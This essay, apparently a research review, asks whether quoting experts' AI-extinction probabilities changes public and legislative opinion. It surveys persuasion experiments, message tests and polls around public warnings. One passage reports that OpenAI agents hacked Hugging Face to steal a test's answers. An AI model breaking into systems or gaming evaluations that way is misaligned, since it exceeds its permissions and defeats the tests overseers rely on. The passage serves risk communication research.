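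*Radical Optionality*, a paper from the research group Institute for Law & AI, offers a partial answer to that. It argues that governments should build the capacity to regulate very powerful AI now, because doing so takes years and cannot wait until such systems exist. The paper starts from "profound uncertainty" about what those systems will be able to do and does not rely on anyone's p(doom), but it assumes a "real possibility" that AI as momentous as the industrial revolution arrives within ten years. This is still a probability, though expressed in words, and someone who thinks the chance is one in a million would not accept it. But people can agree on it much more easily than on the chance of extinction, and a government that has already hired experts and written emergency powers can act quickly if evidence of danger grows.

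On some questions no policy is safe under both views, and Narayanan and Kapoor admit that openly available models are one of them. Sharing models widely strengthens defenses and keeps power from concentrating if AI turns out to be a normal technology, but it might release something nobody can recall if superintelligence is possible and hard to control. They recommend cautiously encouraging openness while staying ready to change course, because they believe that AI will spread slowly and that people can control it without solving alignment. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes both beliefs. A legislator voting on whether companies may release such models has to judge which group is more likely to be right, even without putting a percentage on it.

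## Experiments on whether expert estimates change beliefs

The few relevant experiments offer little evidence that quoting an expert's risk estimate makes listeners take the danger more seriously, as advocates usually hope it will. When AI Impacts tested eleven short arguments on the American public, the one that cited experts' estimates did the least to raise people's own estimates. Longer warnings have raised people's estimates more clearly. Researchers have seldom reported whether such warnings also increase support for a law.

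### The AI Impacts test

Katja Grace and Nathan Young listed arguments that AI threatens humanity, then ran four polls to see whether the ones they found weakest would also fail to persuade the public. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, from September 2024, describes the results. About 570 Americans took part, 500 of them in the main round, all recruited through an online platform. Grace calls the work a "small and scrappy poll" without careful analysis or error checking.

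Participants first estimated how likely it was that very advanced AI, if humanity developed it, would cause people to "go extinct or be substantially disempowered". Each then read one argument, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and estimated the probability again. Ten of the arguments were real, and the eleventh was a control that had the same introduction but said only that AI might contribute substantially to music production.

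In the main round, 65 percent of the 500 participants gave the same probability twice, 20 percent (about 100 people) raised it and 15 percent (about 75) lowered it. Among those who read a real argument, the average rose by about 1.3 percent, which almost certainly means percentage points. This is a small change from the average starting estimate of 24 percent, and it may be partly noise. If everyone who changed their answer had been equally likely to raise or lower it, a gap between the two groups at least this large would appear about 7 percent of the time.

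The argument from expert opinion ranked last at raising estimates of the risk. The control argument about music ranked third from last, yet people found it the third most compelling, perhaps because they agreed that AI will change music. An advocate who asks a focus group whether a message is "compelling" may therefore learn very little about whether it changes anyone's estimate.

The three most effective arguments were about familiar human problems becoming worse: people with clashing values gaining enormous power, AI speeding up the invention of dangerous technologies, and events moving too fast for anyone to control. Arguments that portray AI as a rival species or a hostile agent came next. If Grace and Young divided the 500 people evenly, only about 45 read each argument, so the exact order could easily change if the poll were repeated.

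### Counterarguments and answer formats

The first, much smaller round had the opposite result. Each argument came with a short list of counterarguments, and 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 did not change. A split as uneven as 21 to 7 would occur by chance only about 1 percent of the time. Estimates rose overall in the second and fourth rounds, after Grace and Young had removed the counterarguments. But they did not randomly assign people to see counterarguments, so something else that changed between the rounds could explain the results.

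If the counterarguments did cause the reversal, that matters for politics, because a lawmaker who hears a warning will usually hear from its opponents too. One reader of the AI Impacts post suggested adding a response to each counterargument. That would be closer to a real debate, and it would show whether people were weighing the objections or just reacting to the fact that there were some.

Participants answered with a slider, a text box or a set of buttons. People using the slider changed their answers more often in both directions, probably because it is hard to hit the same point twice. People using the buttons gave much lower initial estimates. Young attributes this to the buttons for "under 1%" and "1–5%" making low answers seem more acceptable.

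The average rise also depends on how AI Impacts scored the buttons. It treated each one as roughly the geometric mean of its range, so "1–5%" counts as about 2 percent (√(1 × 5)) and "5–25%" as about 11 percent (√(5 × 25)). If one person in seven moved up from the first button to the second, a change of 9 points, and nobody else moved, the average would rise by 1.3 points. The median starting estimate across all formats was also 11 percent, which may just be the value assigned to the "5–25%" button.

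The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 persuasion tournament, found a far larger effect of this kind. College graduates answering in percentages gave a median 2 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. In a follow-up survey, people from the same sample first read examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their median was 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower. Most people evidently do not have a settled probability in mind, so a change of a percentage point or two between questions is weak evidence that their beliefs have changed.

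### Did the experts' number pull estimates down?

The argument from expert opinion, as given in AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk*, is that median AI researchers, forecasters and other specialists often put "substantial credence (e.g. 5%)" on extinction or similar disempowerment. But the median participant's initial estimate was 11 percent, so the experts' figure was lower than most participants' own.

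A reader of the AI Impacts post proposed as an explanation that people first state a higher probability than they really believe, then shift toward the number the experts gave. The reader doubted that the typical American truly expects a one in nine chance of extinction, since the world would look very different if so. The second step is *anchoring*, the pull of a stated number on a person's own estimate, which can raise or lower that estimate.

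Even a weak pull would be enough. Suppose that everyone moves a tenth of the way from their first answer toward 5 percent:

| First answer | Second answer | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.4% | +0.4 |
| 11% (the median) | 10.4% | −0.6 |
| 24% (the mean) | 22.1% | −1.9 |
| 60% | 54.5% | −5.5 |

The group's average would fall by 1.9 points (0.1 × (5 − 24)), more than the 1.3 points that the real arguments added on average. A shift of only 7 percent of the way would cancel that rise. The highest estimates would fall the furthest, so the average could drop noticeably even if many participants barely changed their estimates.

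On this account, the best-known risk figures would affect listeners differently. The researchers' mean of 14.4 percent would raise the median participant's estimate, which was 11 percent, but lower the group's mean, which was 24 percent. Most of Hinton's 10 to 20 percent range is also above the group's median, but all of it is below the mean. Amodei's 25 percent would leave the mean almost unchanged. An advocate who quotes 5 percent to a similar audience may reassure its most worried members.

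Participants may have been anchored by the number, but they may also have learned something from it. A person who starts at 24 percent, trusts experts, and learns that they estimate 5 percent has a good reason to lower that figure. Another reader of AI Impacts pointed out that a 5 percent risk supports the claim that catastrophe is possible, not that it is likely. The argument gives someone who already thought catastrophe possible no reason to raise their estimate.

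Distrust of experts could also contribute. Readers of LessWrong, a forum that often discusses AI risk, rated expert opinion the least compelling item in a poll attached to *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, a version of the same list. One reader objected that AI experts had a terrible forecasting record and that their answers changed with small differences in wording. But distrust would lead people to ignore the figure, so it explains the lack of an increase better than it explains a decrease. LessWrong readers also know far more about the surveys than most Americans do.

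It is not certain which number people saw. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, a copy of the list from August 2024, has "0.4% to 5%" where the other version has "e.g. 5%". If people saw the lower range, it would have pulled their estimates down further.

AI Impacts has released its data, so the existing answers could provide a partial check. If seeing the number moved people's estimates toward it, those who started below 5 percent should have gone up after reading the argument, and those who started above it should have gone down. The fall should also be smaller among people who used the buttons, because they started lower. But with only about 45 readers, very few would have started below 5 percent.

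### An experiment that would settle it

A proper test would vary the number and keep everything else the same. Experimenters could randomly assign people to read the same passage about expert opinion with no figure, or with a figure of 1, 5, 25 or 50 percent. Since published estimates run from near zero to 99 percent, experimenters could truthfully introduce each number with "some experts estimate". People's final estimates should rise with the figure if it influences them, and should be about the same across groups if people ignore experts.

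Two additions would help explain the result. Experimenters could give one group a randomly drawn number and ask whether the risk is above or below it. If people moved their estimates toward that number, they could not be learning from it, because it was random. Experimenters could also omit the first probability question for half of each group, because people who have just given an answer may be reluctant to change it.

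Such a study would have to be large. If answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, which is plausible when the mean is 24, each group would need about 1,090 people to give an 80 percent chance of detecting a 3-point difference between two groups (2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (25/3)²). Five groups would need roughly 5,400 people, nearly eleven times as many as the main AI Impacts round. The experimenters should ask separately about a specific bill, and ask again some weeks later.

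No published experiment appears to have varied a risk figure in this way. The closest work, *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026), reports two preregistered experiments on expert agreement. Messages about scientific consensus increased support for beneficial uses of AI. Citing expert agreement can therefore change opinion about AI, but experts do not agree on the chance of extinction.

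### News stories, headlines and a public lecture

Full-length news items have produced bigger changes than AI Impacts' short arguments. In April 2023, Existential Risk Observatory's *AI X-risk in the News* surveyed 350 Americans before and after they read or watched one of seven items, 50 per item. The average estimate of the chance of human extinction rose after every item, by about 4 to 11 percentage points. The largest rise followed a Time article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Concern on a scale from 0 to 10 rose by 0.7 to 1.5 points.

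In this study, items from trusted outlets generally had more effect. But no participants saw an unrelated story for comparison, and after being shown an article about extinction, participants could easily guess which survey answers the researchers wanted. The rises of 4 to 11 points therefore probably overestimate lasting change. They also cannot show whether any number in an article mattered more than the article's reasons or tone.

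The largest and most careful experiments avoid some of these problems. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered studies with 10,800 participants, most of them American and 1,500 of them British. One group read five headlines with short introductions about AI as an existential threat. Others read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the writing consistent, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times.

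The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third, or 6 to 7 percent of the scale's range. On a ten-point scale in the third study, ratings rose by 0.31 points, but this was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests they ran.

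Participants rated how likely it was that AI would cause *or be capable of causing* the harm, so their ratings are not quite beliefs about probability. Hoes and Gilardi realized that this question might mix different judgements. In later studies they added separate questions about likelihood within ten years and about impact, but all the effects on existential risk that they report in the article are for capability. They also did not vary a risk figure, so their results concern a set of alarming headlines as a whole.

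The experiments were mainly designed to test the complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. Representative Lofgren made a similar complaint about SB 1047. In the second study, people who had read the extinction headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower out of ten, a result just short of statistical significance after correction. In the larger third study, those who had read them rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily have been chance. Participants in every group thought AI more likely to cause present harms than existential ones.

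This is good evidence that one set of headlines does not make individuals care less about present harms. It does not rule out distraction in a legislature, where committees have limited time and a hearing on superintelligence can displace one on deepfakes, even if members remain just as worried about deepfakes.

A live event in March 2026 appears to have affected its audience more. Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Yudkowsky, followed by about 35 minutes of conversation with the physicist Greg Kestin and some audience questions. Of roughly 180 people present, 89 answered the same survey before and after. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment rose from 50 to 70 percent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

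The change in the median overstates the effect. People chose from seven ranges, each scored at its midpoint, so when the median moved up one range, from 40–60 percent to 60–80 percent, it rose 20 points. The average rose only about 6 points, from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Fifty-four people did not change their answer, 29 raised it and 6 lowered it.

The 15 people who said they had previously heard "a little" about the subject changed their estimates the most. Sixty percent raised them, none lowered them, and the average rise was 12 points. Among the 32 who had heard "a great deal", the average rise was 3 points. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them. Two people are too few to show that experts react differently, but the broader pattern suggests that warnings have less effect on people who have heard them before.

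Kestin raised counterarguments during the conversation, and estimates still rose, unlike in the first AI Impacts poll. Soares was there to answer them, which may explain the difference. But the audience had chosen to attend, there was no control group, and people who have just listened to a speaker may feel some pressure to agree with him, even when answering anonymously. Soares also wrote the paper with Kestin, so he helped measure his own effect on the audience.

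### From belief to support for policy

The Harvard survey measured agreement with the 2023 extinction statement, which came close to a policy question. Agreement rose from 93 to 96 percent, and strong agreement from 73 to 85 percent. Almost everyone already agreed at the start, so overall agreement had little room to rise. Agreement also doesn't establish support for legislation, since a person could endorse the statement and oppose every AI bill in Congress.

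In a master's dissertation at Oxford, *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, Johanna measured risk beliefs and policy support separately. The experiment randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles about catastrophic AI risk. One article was frightening, one stressed promising ways to reduce the risk, and one moved from fear to hope. The frightening article raised perceived risk the most. Nine percent of its readers called the existential risk "extremely high", compared with 2 percent of the control group.

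All three articles raised support for a federal agency to regulate AI above the control group's level. Support was highest after the hopeful article, but the differences among the three were not statistically significant. People who thought regulation would work were more likely to support it. The frightening article, however, raised support for a six-month pause in AI development more than the other two did.

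These results suggest that raising perceived risk does most to build support for drastic measures, while advocates of ordinary regulation also need to explain how the rules would reduce the danger. The evidence is preliminary, and the author warns that the study tested too many things without firm hypotheses. The study also did not randomly vary people's belief that regulation works, so those who already favored regulation may have had more faith in it. Nor did it compare the effects of different risk figures.

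In their second study, Hoes and Gilardi asked people about their support for AI policies and invited them to sign a petition for responsible AI development. The article does not report the results for either measure, though they could have provided much stronger evidence. Without them, it is unclear whether a quarter-point rise in perceived capability comes with more support for regulation.

### AI experts

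People who work on AI may be harder to persuade than the public, and they are harder to study. Field randomly assigned the experts in his 2025 survey to read an excerpt by Stuart Russell, an essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy, a vivid near-future scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a Wired article that did not mention AGI or extinction. Before and after reading, the experts rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated".

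Concern rose slightly after the readings, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 of the 111 experts got past this stage, or about 22 for each text. Their answers to a typical statement had a standard deviation of about 1.2 points on the five-point scale. Comparing the final answers of two groups of 22 would reliably detect only differences of about one point or more, which is far more than a few minutes of reading is likely to produce. Comparing each person's answers before and after is more sensitive, but could still have missed a modest effect.

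Experts found Russell's excerpt the most plausible of the four. This might mean that a respected colleague's reasoning persuades them better than a dramatic scenario, though the groups were small. None of the nine statements involved estimating a probability or mentioned a law.

Longer discussion has not obviously changed beliefs more. In a follow-up to the persuasion tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together people who were skeptical of AI risk and people who were worried about it. They talked at length online and on video calls, and each side heard the other's estimates many times. By the end, the skeptics' median estimate of an existential catastrophe by 2100 had risen from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the worried group's had fallen from 25 to 20 percent.

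### Legislators and officials

Researchers do not appear to have published any experiment that measures the effect of giving a risk figure to legislators, their staff or government officials. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes the closest study, which was run in late 2021, before ChatGPT's release. Schiff and Schiff worked with a nonpartisan think tank to send each of about 7,300 US state legislators one of six emails, chosen at random. Some emails told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error. Others offered neutral expert information with a fact sheet, and a control version only described the think tank.

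Emails with stories raised legislators' engagement by 30 percent relative to the control email, and emails with expert information raised it about as much. For example, if 10 percent of legislators had engaged with the control email, 13 percent would have engaged with a story. Emails about ethical and social effects drew as much engagement as emails about the economy and competition with China, regardless of the legislator's party.

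Schiff and Schiff counted a legislator as engaged if someone clicked on the material, or registered for or attended a webinar. An assistant may have done the clicking, and clicks do not measure what anyone believed or how they would vote. The emails were also not about extinction. Still, the study is some reason to doubt that lawmakers respond more to expert information than to an account of one person's experience, and advocates could take such accounts from recent incidents.

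Surveys of officials can describe their attitudes but not what changes them. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed 524 elected county, city and township officials in spring 2022 and 504 a year later. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56 to 74 percent overall and from 43 to 68 percent among Republicans. The share who expected AI's overall effect by 2100 to be negative rose from 35 to 55 percent.

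The second survey took place in May and June 2023, shortly after the pause letter and around the time of the extinction statement. ChatGPT had also appeared between the two surveys, and news coverage of every kind of AI problem had grown, so the warnings may not have caused these changes.

Hatz and colleagues also found that Democratic and Republican officials had similar expectations about most of AI's risks and benefits, but Democrats were consistently more willing to regulate. Officials who agree about the risks can therefore disagree about regulation because they have different views of government.

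Results from the public cannot fill this gap, because lawmakers differ from survey participants in ways that could make the effect larger or smaller. Members of Congress who have sat through several AI hearings may resemble the well-informed Harvard attendees, whose beliefs hardly changed. But 52 percent of the local officials felt inadequately informed to make decisions about AI, and officials who feel this way might rely more on an expert's estimate. Legislators who change position may also lose donors or a primary election, a risk that survey participants don't face.

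An experiment with legislators is feasible. Zelizer (2018), in *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?*, randomly assigned state legislators to receive policy research on pending proposals. An advocacy group could similarly send half of the offices, chosen at random, a briefing sheet that opens with a risk figure and the other half the same sheet without it, then compare how many members in each half sponsor the bill. With all 7,300 or so state legislators and a model bill in every state, such a study could reliably detect a rise in sponsorship from 5 percent to about 6.5 percent. Detecting a rise that small would require more participants if colleagues in the same chamber compared their sheets or copied one another's decisions.

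## Message tests: extinction, nearer harms and real incidents

Two large tests, one in the United States and one in Britain, compared which AI dangers move people to act, and extinction came last in both. In American focus groups in the summer of 2026, conservatives found catastrophe hard to believe until they heard about a real incident. Participants supported specific AI rules whether or not they feared a catastrophe.

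A *message test* shows people different political messages and compares their reactions, often to help a client decide what to say. Message tests usually measure how appealing a message is or whether it makes people want to do something, such as sign a petition, whereas experiments like the one by AI Impacts measure whether an argument changes people's estimates of the risk. Message tests also compare whole messages, which tend to differ in topic, tone and evidence at once, so the results don't show why one message did better. The strategist Anat Shenker-Osorio makes a broader criticism in Cross Tabs' *Say What You're For* (2025), that most such tests do not reflect how people really encounter campaigns.

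### Jobs and children against extinction

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. They wrote three messages for each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health, and weapons of mass destruction. They kept the messages similar in length and weighted the answers by age, education, 2024 presidential vote and other characteristics.

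Their method, maximum difference scaling (MaxDiff), forces people to choose between messages, whereas on an ordinary scale of 1 to 5 they can rate everything highly. Each question showed four messages picked at random, and respondents chose the most and least compelling. Over 15 questions, a respondent saw each of the 18 messages about 3.3 times on average (15 × 4 / 18). A message that people pick as best and worst equally often scores about zero.

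Messages about jobs had the highest average score. The three messages about children also had consistently very high scores. Weapons of mass destruction scored in the middle, and existential risk had the lowest average. Existential risk ranked last or second-last in most groups, but fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24. This differs from the paper's abstract, which describes it as the lowest theme "across all demographics".

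These scores are relative because every group saw messages, so a message could come last and still have moved people. The averages also depend on the quality of each draft. Mental health scored badly mainly because of one message about an AI therapist, and without it the theme would have averaged zero. A weak draft could have lowered extinction's average in the same way. Swayable's *Six insights for building winning campaigns in 2026* warns against ranking issues by the average performance of advertisements about them, because the averages mostly reflect the quality of the messages that campaigns chose to test. It reports that the best-performing advertisements could persuade on any topic. Swayable sells message testing, so it has an interest in saying that wording matters, but the therapist message supports its point.

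The theme of weapons of mass destruction, the first harm listed in California's SB 1047, had a middling score and did best with Trump voters and the oldest respondents. An attack with such weapons would also be a catastrophe, so Americans in this test were not indifferent to catastrophes in general. Extinction may have scored lower partly because it is harder to picture how it would happen.

The test provides no evidence about the effect of citing risk figures. Trippenbach and colleagues compared tactics such as describing a risk, appealing to consensus and telling a story, but they did not compare extinction messages with and without a probability. Their discussion of the results does not mention a percentage in any of the three messages. Even if one had included Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20 percent, the test could not have isolated the number's effect, because the messages also differed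 in other ways.

### Why extinction might fail to mobilize

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to engage with dangers they cannot relate to their own lives. They acknowledge that they inferred all this from research on other subjects and have no direct experimental evidence that it applies to AI.

The idea that people avoid reminders of death fits their own evidence poorly. They report that public interest surged after a 16-year-old who had confided in a chatbot killed himself, and their focus groups kept returning to his case and a similar one, though both are reminders of death. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that newcomers to the subject at the Harvard talk also moved toward the warning that everyone would die, though they had chosen to attend.

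Misjudging exponential growth could explain why people find a sudden leap to superintelligence unrealistic. It matters much less for a message that says only that AI could kill everyone, because people can understand that message without following a growth curve.

Personal relevance is the most plausible explanation, but only if it includes concern for other people. Respondents aged 65 and over with adult children were among the most responsive to messages about jobs and children, although most people that age no longer have a career ahead of them or a child at home. People without children ranked the children's theme second.

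The Seismic Foundation wrote the paper with the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, to argue that campaigns should focus on everyday harms. In *Messages, frames and messengers*, a communications practitioner describes it as a single report arguing for one strategy. Other researchers have since reached a similar result for extinction by a different method, which makes the paper's extinction result more credible.

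### A trial with a real petition

Social Change Lab, a British organization that studies protest movements, ran a randomized trial with 3,467 British adults in March 2026. Each participant read about one of several AI harms, and the Lab then measured their willingness to act. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay by a technology entrepreneur, reports the scores shown here beside the American results.

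| Theme | American MaxDiff test, October 2025 | British trial, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Not tested | 100 |
| Jobs | Highest | 58 |
| Children | High | No score reported |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Middling | No score reported |
| Relationships | Not a separate theme | 38 |
| Extinction | Lowest | 14 |

The two tests gave different results for messages about jobs. The countries, texts and measures all differed, so there are several possible reasons, but the American researchers' focus groups suggest one. Participants cared deeply about their jobs but often saw retraining as their own responsibility, and rarely connected the threat with political action. People can therefore choose a message about jobs as the most compelling even if it leads few of them to a campaign.

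The Lab said in its Manifund funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, that it wanted to measure real actions as well as intentions. By the end of the trial, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation. Signing a petition is better evidence of willingness to act than choosing between slogans, though it still takes little effort. The entrepreneur's essay does not give the signing rate for each harm, and extinction's score of 14 does not mean that 14 percent of people who read the extinction message were willing to act.

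The trial reportedly covered eleven harms, which would put about 315 people in each group if the Lab divided them evenly. With a signing rate around 25 percent, a trial with groups of that size can reliably detect a gap of about 10 percentage points between two harms (2.8 × √(2 × 0.25 × 0.75/315)), but not a much smaller one. The scores also call for some caution because they come secondhand, from an essay that misdescribes one of Trippenbach and colleagues' explanations.

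The essay reports that anger was the only emotion that predicted action. Harms already happening and concern for others also did more to prompt action. Anger may not be the cause, since people who already distrust AI companies could be both angrier and more willing to sign. Still, advocates should not assume that frightening people will get them to act.

Reading about AI-enabled warfare reportedly raised concern about extinction more than reading about extinction itself did. As with the message about weapons of mass destruction in the American test, people seem to respond better when they can see how the disaster would happen.

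### Company leaders and the Hugging Face break-in

The opinion research firm Engagious ran *dial tests*, in which participants turn a dial to rate a script moment by moment. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups, on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August, with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. The firm expected a script to work best if it began with problems people already worried about, moved on to catastrophic risks, and then asked for regulation.

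The July script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as a reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Torres's briefing sheet for Congress relies on the same kind of messenger. Engagious mentions the three men's warnings but no percentages, so the July result is better evidence about their value as messengers than about the effect of risk figures.

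By August, more details had emerged about OpenAI's agents hacking Hugging Face. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* explains that the agents did this to steal the answers to a test. Engagious replaced the company leaders in its message with an account of the incident. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. The firm reports "a sizable persuasive effect" and says that the future dangers no longer struck people as implausible fearmongering.

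However, the firm had changed the script in at least three ways.

| Part of the script | July | August |
|---|---|---|
| Reason to take catastrophe seriously | Warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei | The Hugging Face break-in |
| What AI does to people | It makes them "dumber" | It is "dehumanizing" |
| Resemblance to science fiction | Not openly acknowledged | Openly acknowledged |

The new line about dehumanization scored much better than the old one, because people who used AI did not think it was making them dumber. The new line may have made them more willing to believe the rest of the script. Admitting that the danger sounded like Hollywood may also have disarmed some skeptics. Participants in August brought up films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *Terminator*, which Engagious thinks gave them a familiar reference point. Trippenbach and colleagues worry that such films make AI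 takeover seem like fantasy. Both could be right if films help people imagine a danger that real incidents make more believable.

Engagious did not randomly assign people to the two scripts, so the August groups may have been more receptive to begin with. In its published summary, the firm does not name a client or give the number of participants or any dial scores, so "sizable" is its own judgement. It also does not report asking participants again days or weeks later, when the shock might have worn off. A better test would randomly assign people to one of four scripts, using either the company leaders' warnings or the break-in, with or without the line about science fiction. Researchers could then measure the effect of the incident separately from the effect of that line.

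Engagious also tested a script for the other side, which participants found weak. The firm lists that script's arguments as better health, more food, economic growth and patient tutoring for children. None denied the danger or attacked a particular rule, which opponents of SB 1047 did successfully. The August script has therefore not been tested against the arguments opponents would make in a legislature.

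### Stories and statistics

A larger experiment supports the idea that a specific case persuades better than an abstract description. In *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read one story about an AI risk. Some stories described an individual victim, while others used statistics to show the scale of the same problem. Both kinds raised concern, but stories about individuals raised it significantly more. Readers also found them more vivid, which statistically accounted for the difference.

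The statistics in those stories described how widespread a problem was, so the result does not apply directly to risk figures. But it does suggest that extinction has a disadvantage as a campaign theme, because it has no victims yet and advocates who want to tell a story about a person have to choose a smaller harm.

### Support for rules without fear of catastrophe

In July, when the case for catastrophe was failing with conservatives, participants still supported all six of the policies that Engagious put to them:

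- tests of AI systems for dangers by the Department of Energy;
- compulsory reporting of worrying incidents;
- a "kill switch" for turning off AI in a crisis;
- tighter export controls on AI chips;
- freedom for states to pass AI safety laws if Congress does nothing;
- more say for citizens over data centers.

They did so whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. Someone who would never join a campaign against extinction may still want companies to report incidents, perhaps because they distrust the companies or worry about their children. A theme's low score in a mobilization test therefore does not reliably show how people feel about a policy that would also reduce the risk of extinction.

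How an advocate describes the policy matters too. Conservatives accepted regulation grudgingly and preferred specific measures to the idea of "more regulation". Some conservative men feared that nothing would restrain China if America restrained itself, but most of them favored a binding international agreement. Liberals liked the measures too, though some doubted that companies would obey them or that the government could enforce them.

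Popular support does not necessarily put pressure on lawmakers. In the Seismic Foundation's surveys of five countries, people ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Trippenbach and colleagues therefore want campaigns to build pressure by talking about everyday harms and direct it toward safety testing, independent audits, liability and whistleblower protection. They concede that such campaigns might win only something much narrower, such as age limits on chatbots. Jobs, their best theme, pose a particular problem because safety tests before a model's release would not save anyone's job. People who join a campaign to protect their work may prefer a halt to data centers or money for retraining.

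Material about catastrophe may increase support for regulation. In a pilot experiment by Wilson, participants studied educational material on AI's catastrophic risks for an average of three minutes. Afterwards, 79 percent said they were more concerned, and 80 percent said they had become more supportive of federal AI rules. These changes were self-reported, however, and participants could probably tell which answer the material was meant to produce.

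None of the six policies Engagious tested would stop companies from developing more powerful AI. People can support incident reporting for many reasons, so its advocates can leave extinction out of the argument. People have much less reason to support a ban on superintelligence unless they think the danger is extreme, so advocates of a ban have to convince them of a danger they find hard to picture. In Johanna's Oxford experiment, the most frightening article also raised support for a six-month pause the most.

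## Polls and political reaction before and after two public warnings

American opinion barely changed in the weeks around the extinction statement of May 2023, which gave no probability. In September 2026, a researcher who had just left Anthropic warned that AI could kill everyone, and a former colleague put the chance above 10 percent within a decade. Politicians reacted much faster than in 2023, but the lawmakers whose responses made the news did not repeat the figure, and it is impossible to tell from the polls whether it changed anyone's mind.

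Comparing polls from before and after a warning can show that opinion changed, but not why. The difference between two polls combines the effect of the warning with any existing trend, other news from the same weeks, changes in question wording, and chance variation between samples. If concern was already growing by one percentage point a month, two polls four months apart would differ by four points even if nobody had heard the warning. Pollsters could compare people who heard the warning with people who missed it, but those who missed it probably follow politics less.

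### Opinion around the 2023 statement

*US public opinion of AI policy and risk* (Elsey and Moss, 2023) reported a survey of 2,444 Americans that Rethink Priorities, a nonprofit research group, ran on 14 April 2023. The group surveyed another 2,407 Americans on 2 and 3 June, three days after the extinction statement appeared. Both times, it asked people how much they worried in daily life about AI's negative effects.

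Between the April and June surveys, the share of respondents who did not worry at all fell from 27 to 24 percent, and the share who worried "a fair amount" rose from 21 to 24 percent. Rethink Priorities (2023) also calculated that a randomly chosen June respondent had a 52 percent chance of being more worried than a randomly chosen April respondent, compared with 50 percent if nothing had changed. It concluded that any increase was small and might be negligible. Geoffrey Hinton also left Google between the two surveys, so even a real increase might not be due to the statement.

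The two surveys are much less useful for tracking belief in extinction, because Rethink Priorities changed the question.

| | April 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | Words, starting from "not at all likely" | A percentage |
| Time frame | 10 years, and separately 50 years | By 2100 |
| Result | 9% thought extinction at least "moderately likely" within 10 years, and 22% within 50 | Mean of 26%, median of 15%, most common answer about 1% |

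The 9 percent in April is a share of the population, while the 26 percent in June is the average of people's estimates, so the two figures don't show that fear of extinction almost tripled in seven weeks. To compare them, a researcher would have to decide which percentages count as "moderately likely". About half the population qualified in June if the threshold is 15 percent, and far fewer if it is 50 percent. The June question also covered 77 years, which by itself should produce higher answers than a question about 50 years.

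In June, 59 percent of Americans agreed with the extinction statement and 26 percent disagreed. The statement didn't exist in April, so there is no earlier level of agreement to compare, and the June result doesn't show that the statement persuaded anyone. Rethink Priorities also cautioned that people who agreed with it might not support particular policies. In April, 70 percent of respondents already favored a federal agency for AI like the one that approves medicines.

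Polls by the firm YouGov allow a comparison over a longer period. In early April 2023, YouGov asked Americans how concerned they were about the possibility of AI causing "the end of the human race on Earth". It repeated the question word for word in November (YouGov, 2023), and MarketingProfs reported the result from late 2024.

| Survey | Adults questioned | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
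| Early April 2023 | 20,810 | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 | 43% |
| 27 November to 3 December 2024 | 1,110 | 36% |

The drop in 2023 is only slightly larger than chance variation would produce, but the later drop is clear. A statement signed by the heads of three leading AI companies did not cause a lasting rise in concern. It may have caused a brief rise that had faded by November, or slowed a decline that would otherwise have been steeper. The April figure might also have been unusually high, because YouGov asked the question soon after the pause letter.

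Elsey and Moss point out that people who told YouGov they were "concerned" about extinction could have meant that they thought it likely, that it would be terrible if it happened, or that they felt anxious about it. When Elsey and Moss asked for the single most likely cause of human extinction, 42 percent chose nuclear war and 4 percent chose AI.

Concern was rising again by mid-2025. YouGov (2025) found a larger share of Americans worried about AI ending the human race in June than in March. Any rise after September 2026 could therefore partly continue a trend that had begun at least a year earlier.

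Politicians were also slow to respond in 2023. Representative Ted Lieu signed the statement, but the hearing at which Senator Blumenthal mentioned extinction took place eight weeks later, and Schumer's forum on long-term risks did not take place until December.

### The warnings of September 2026

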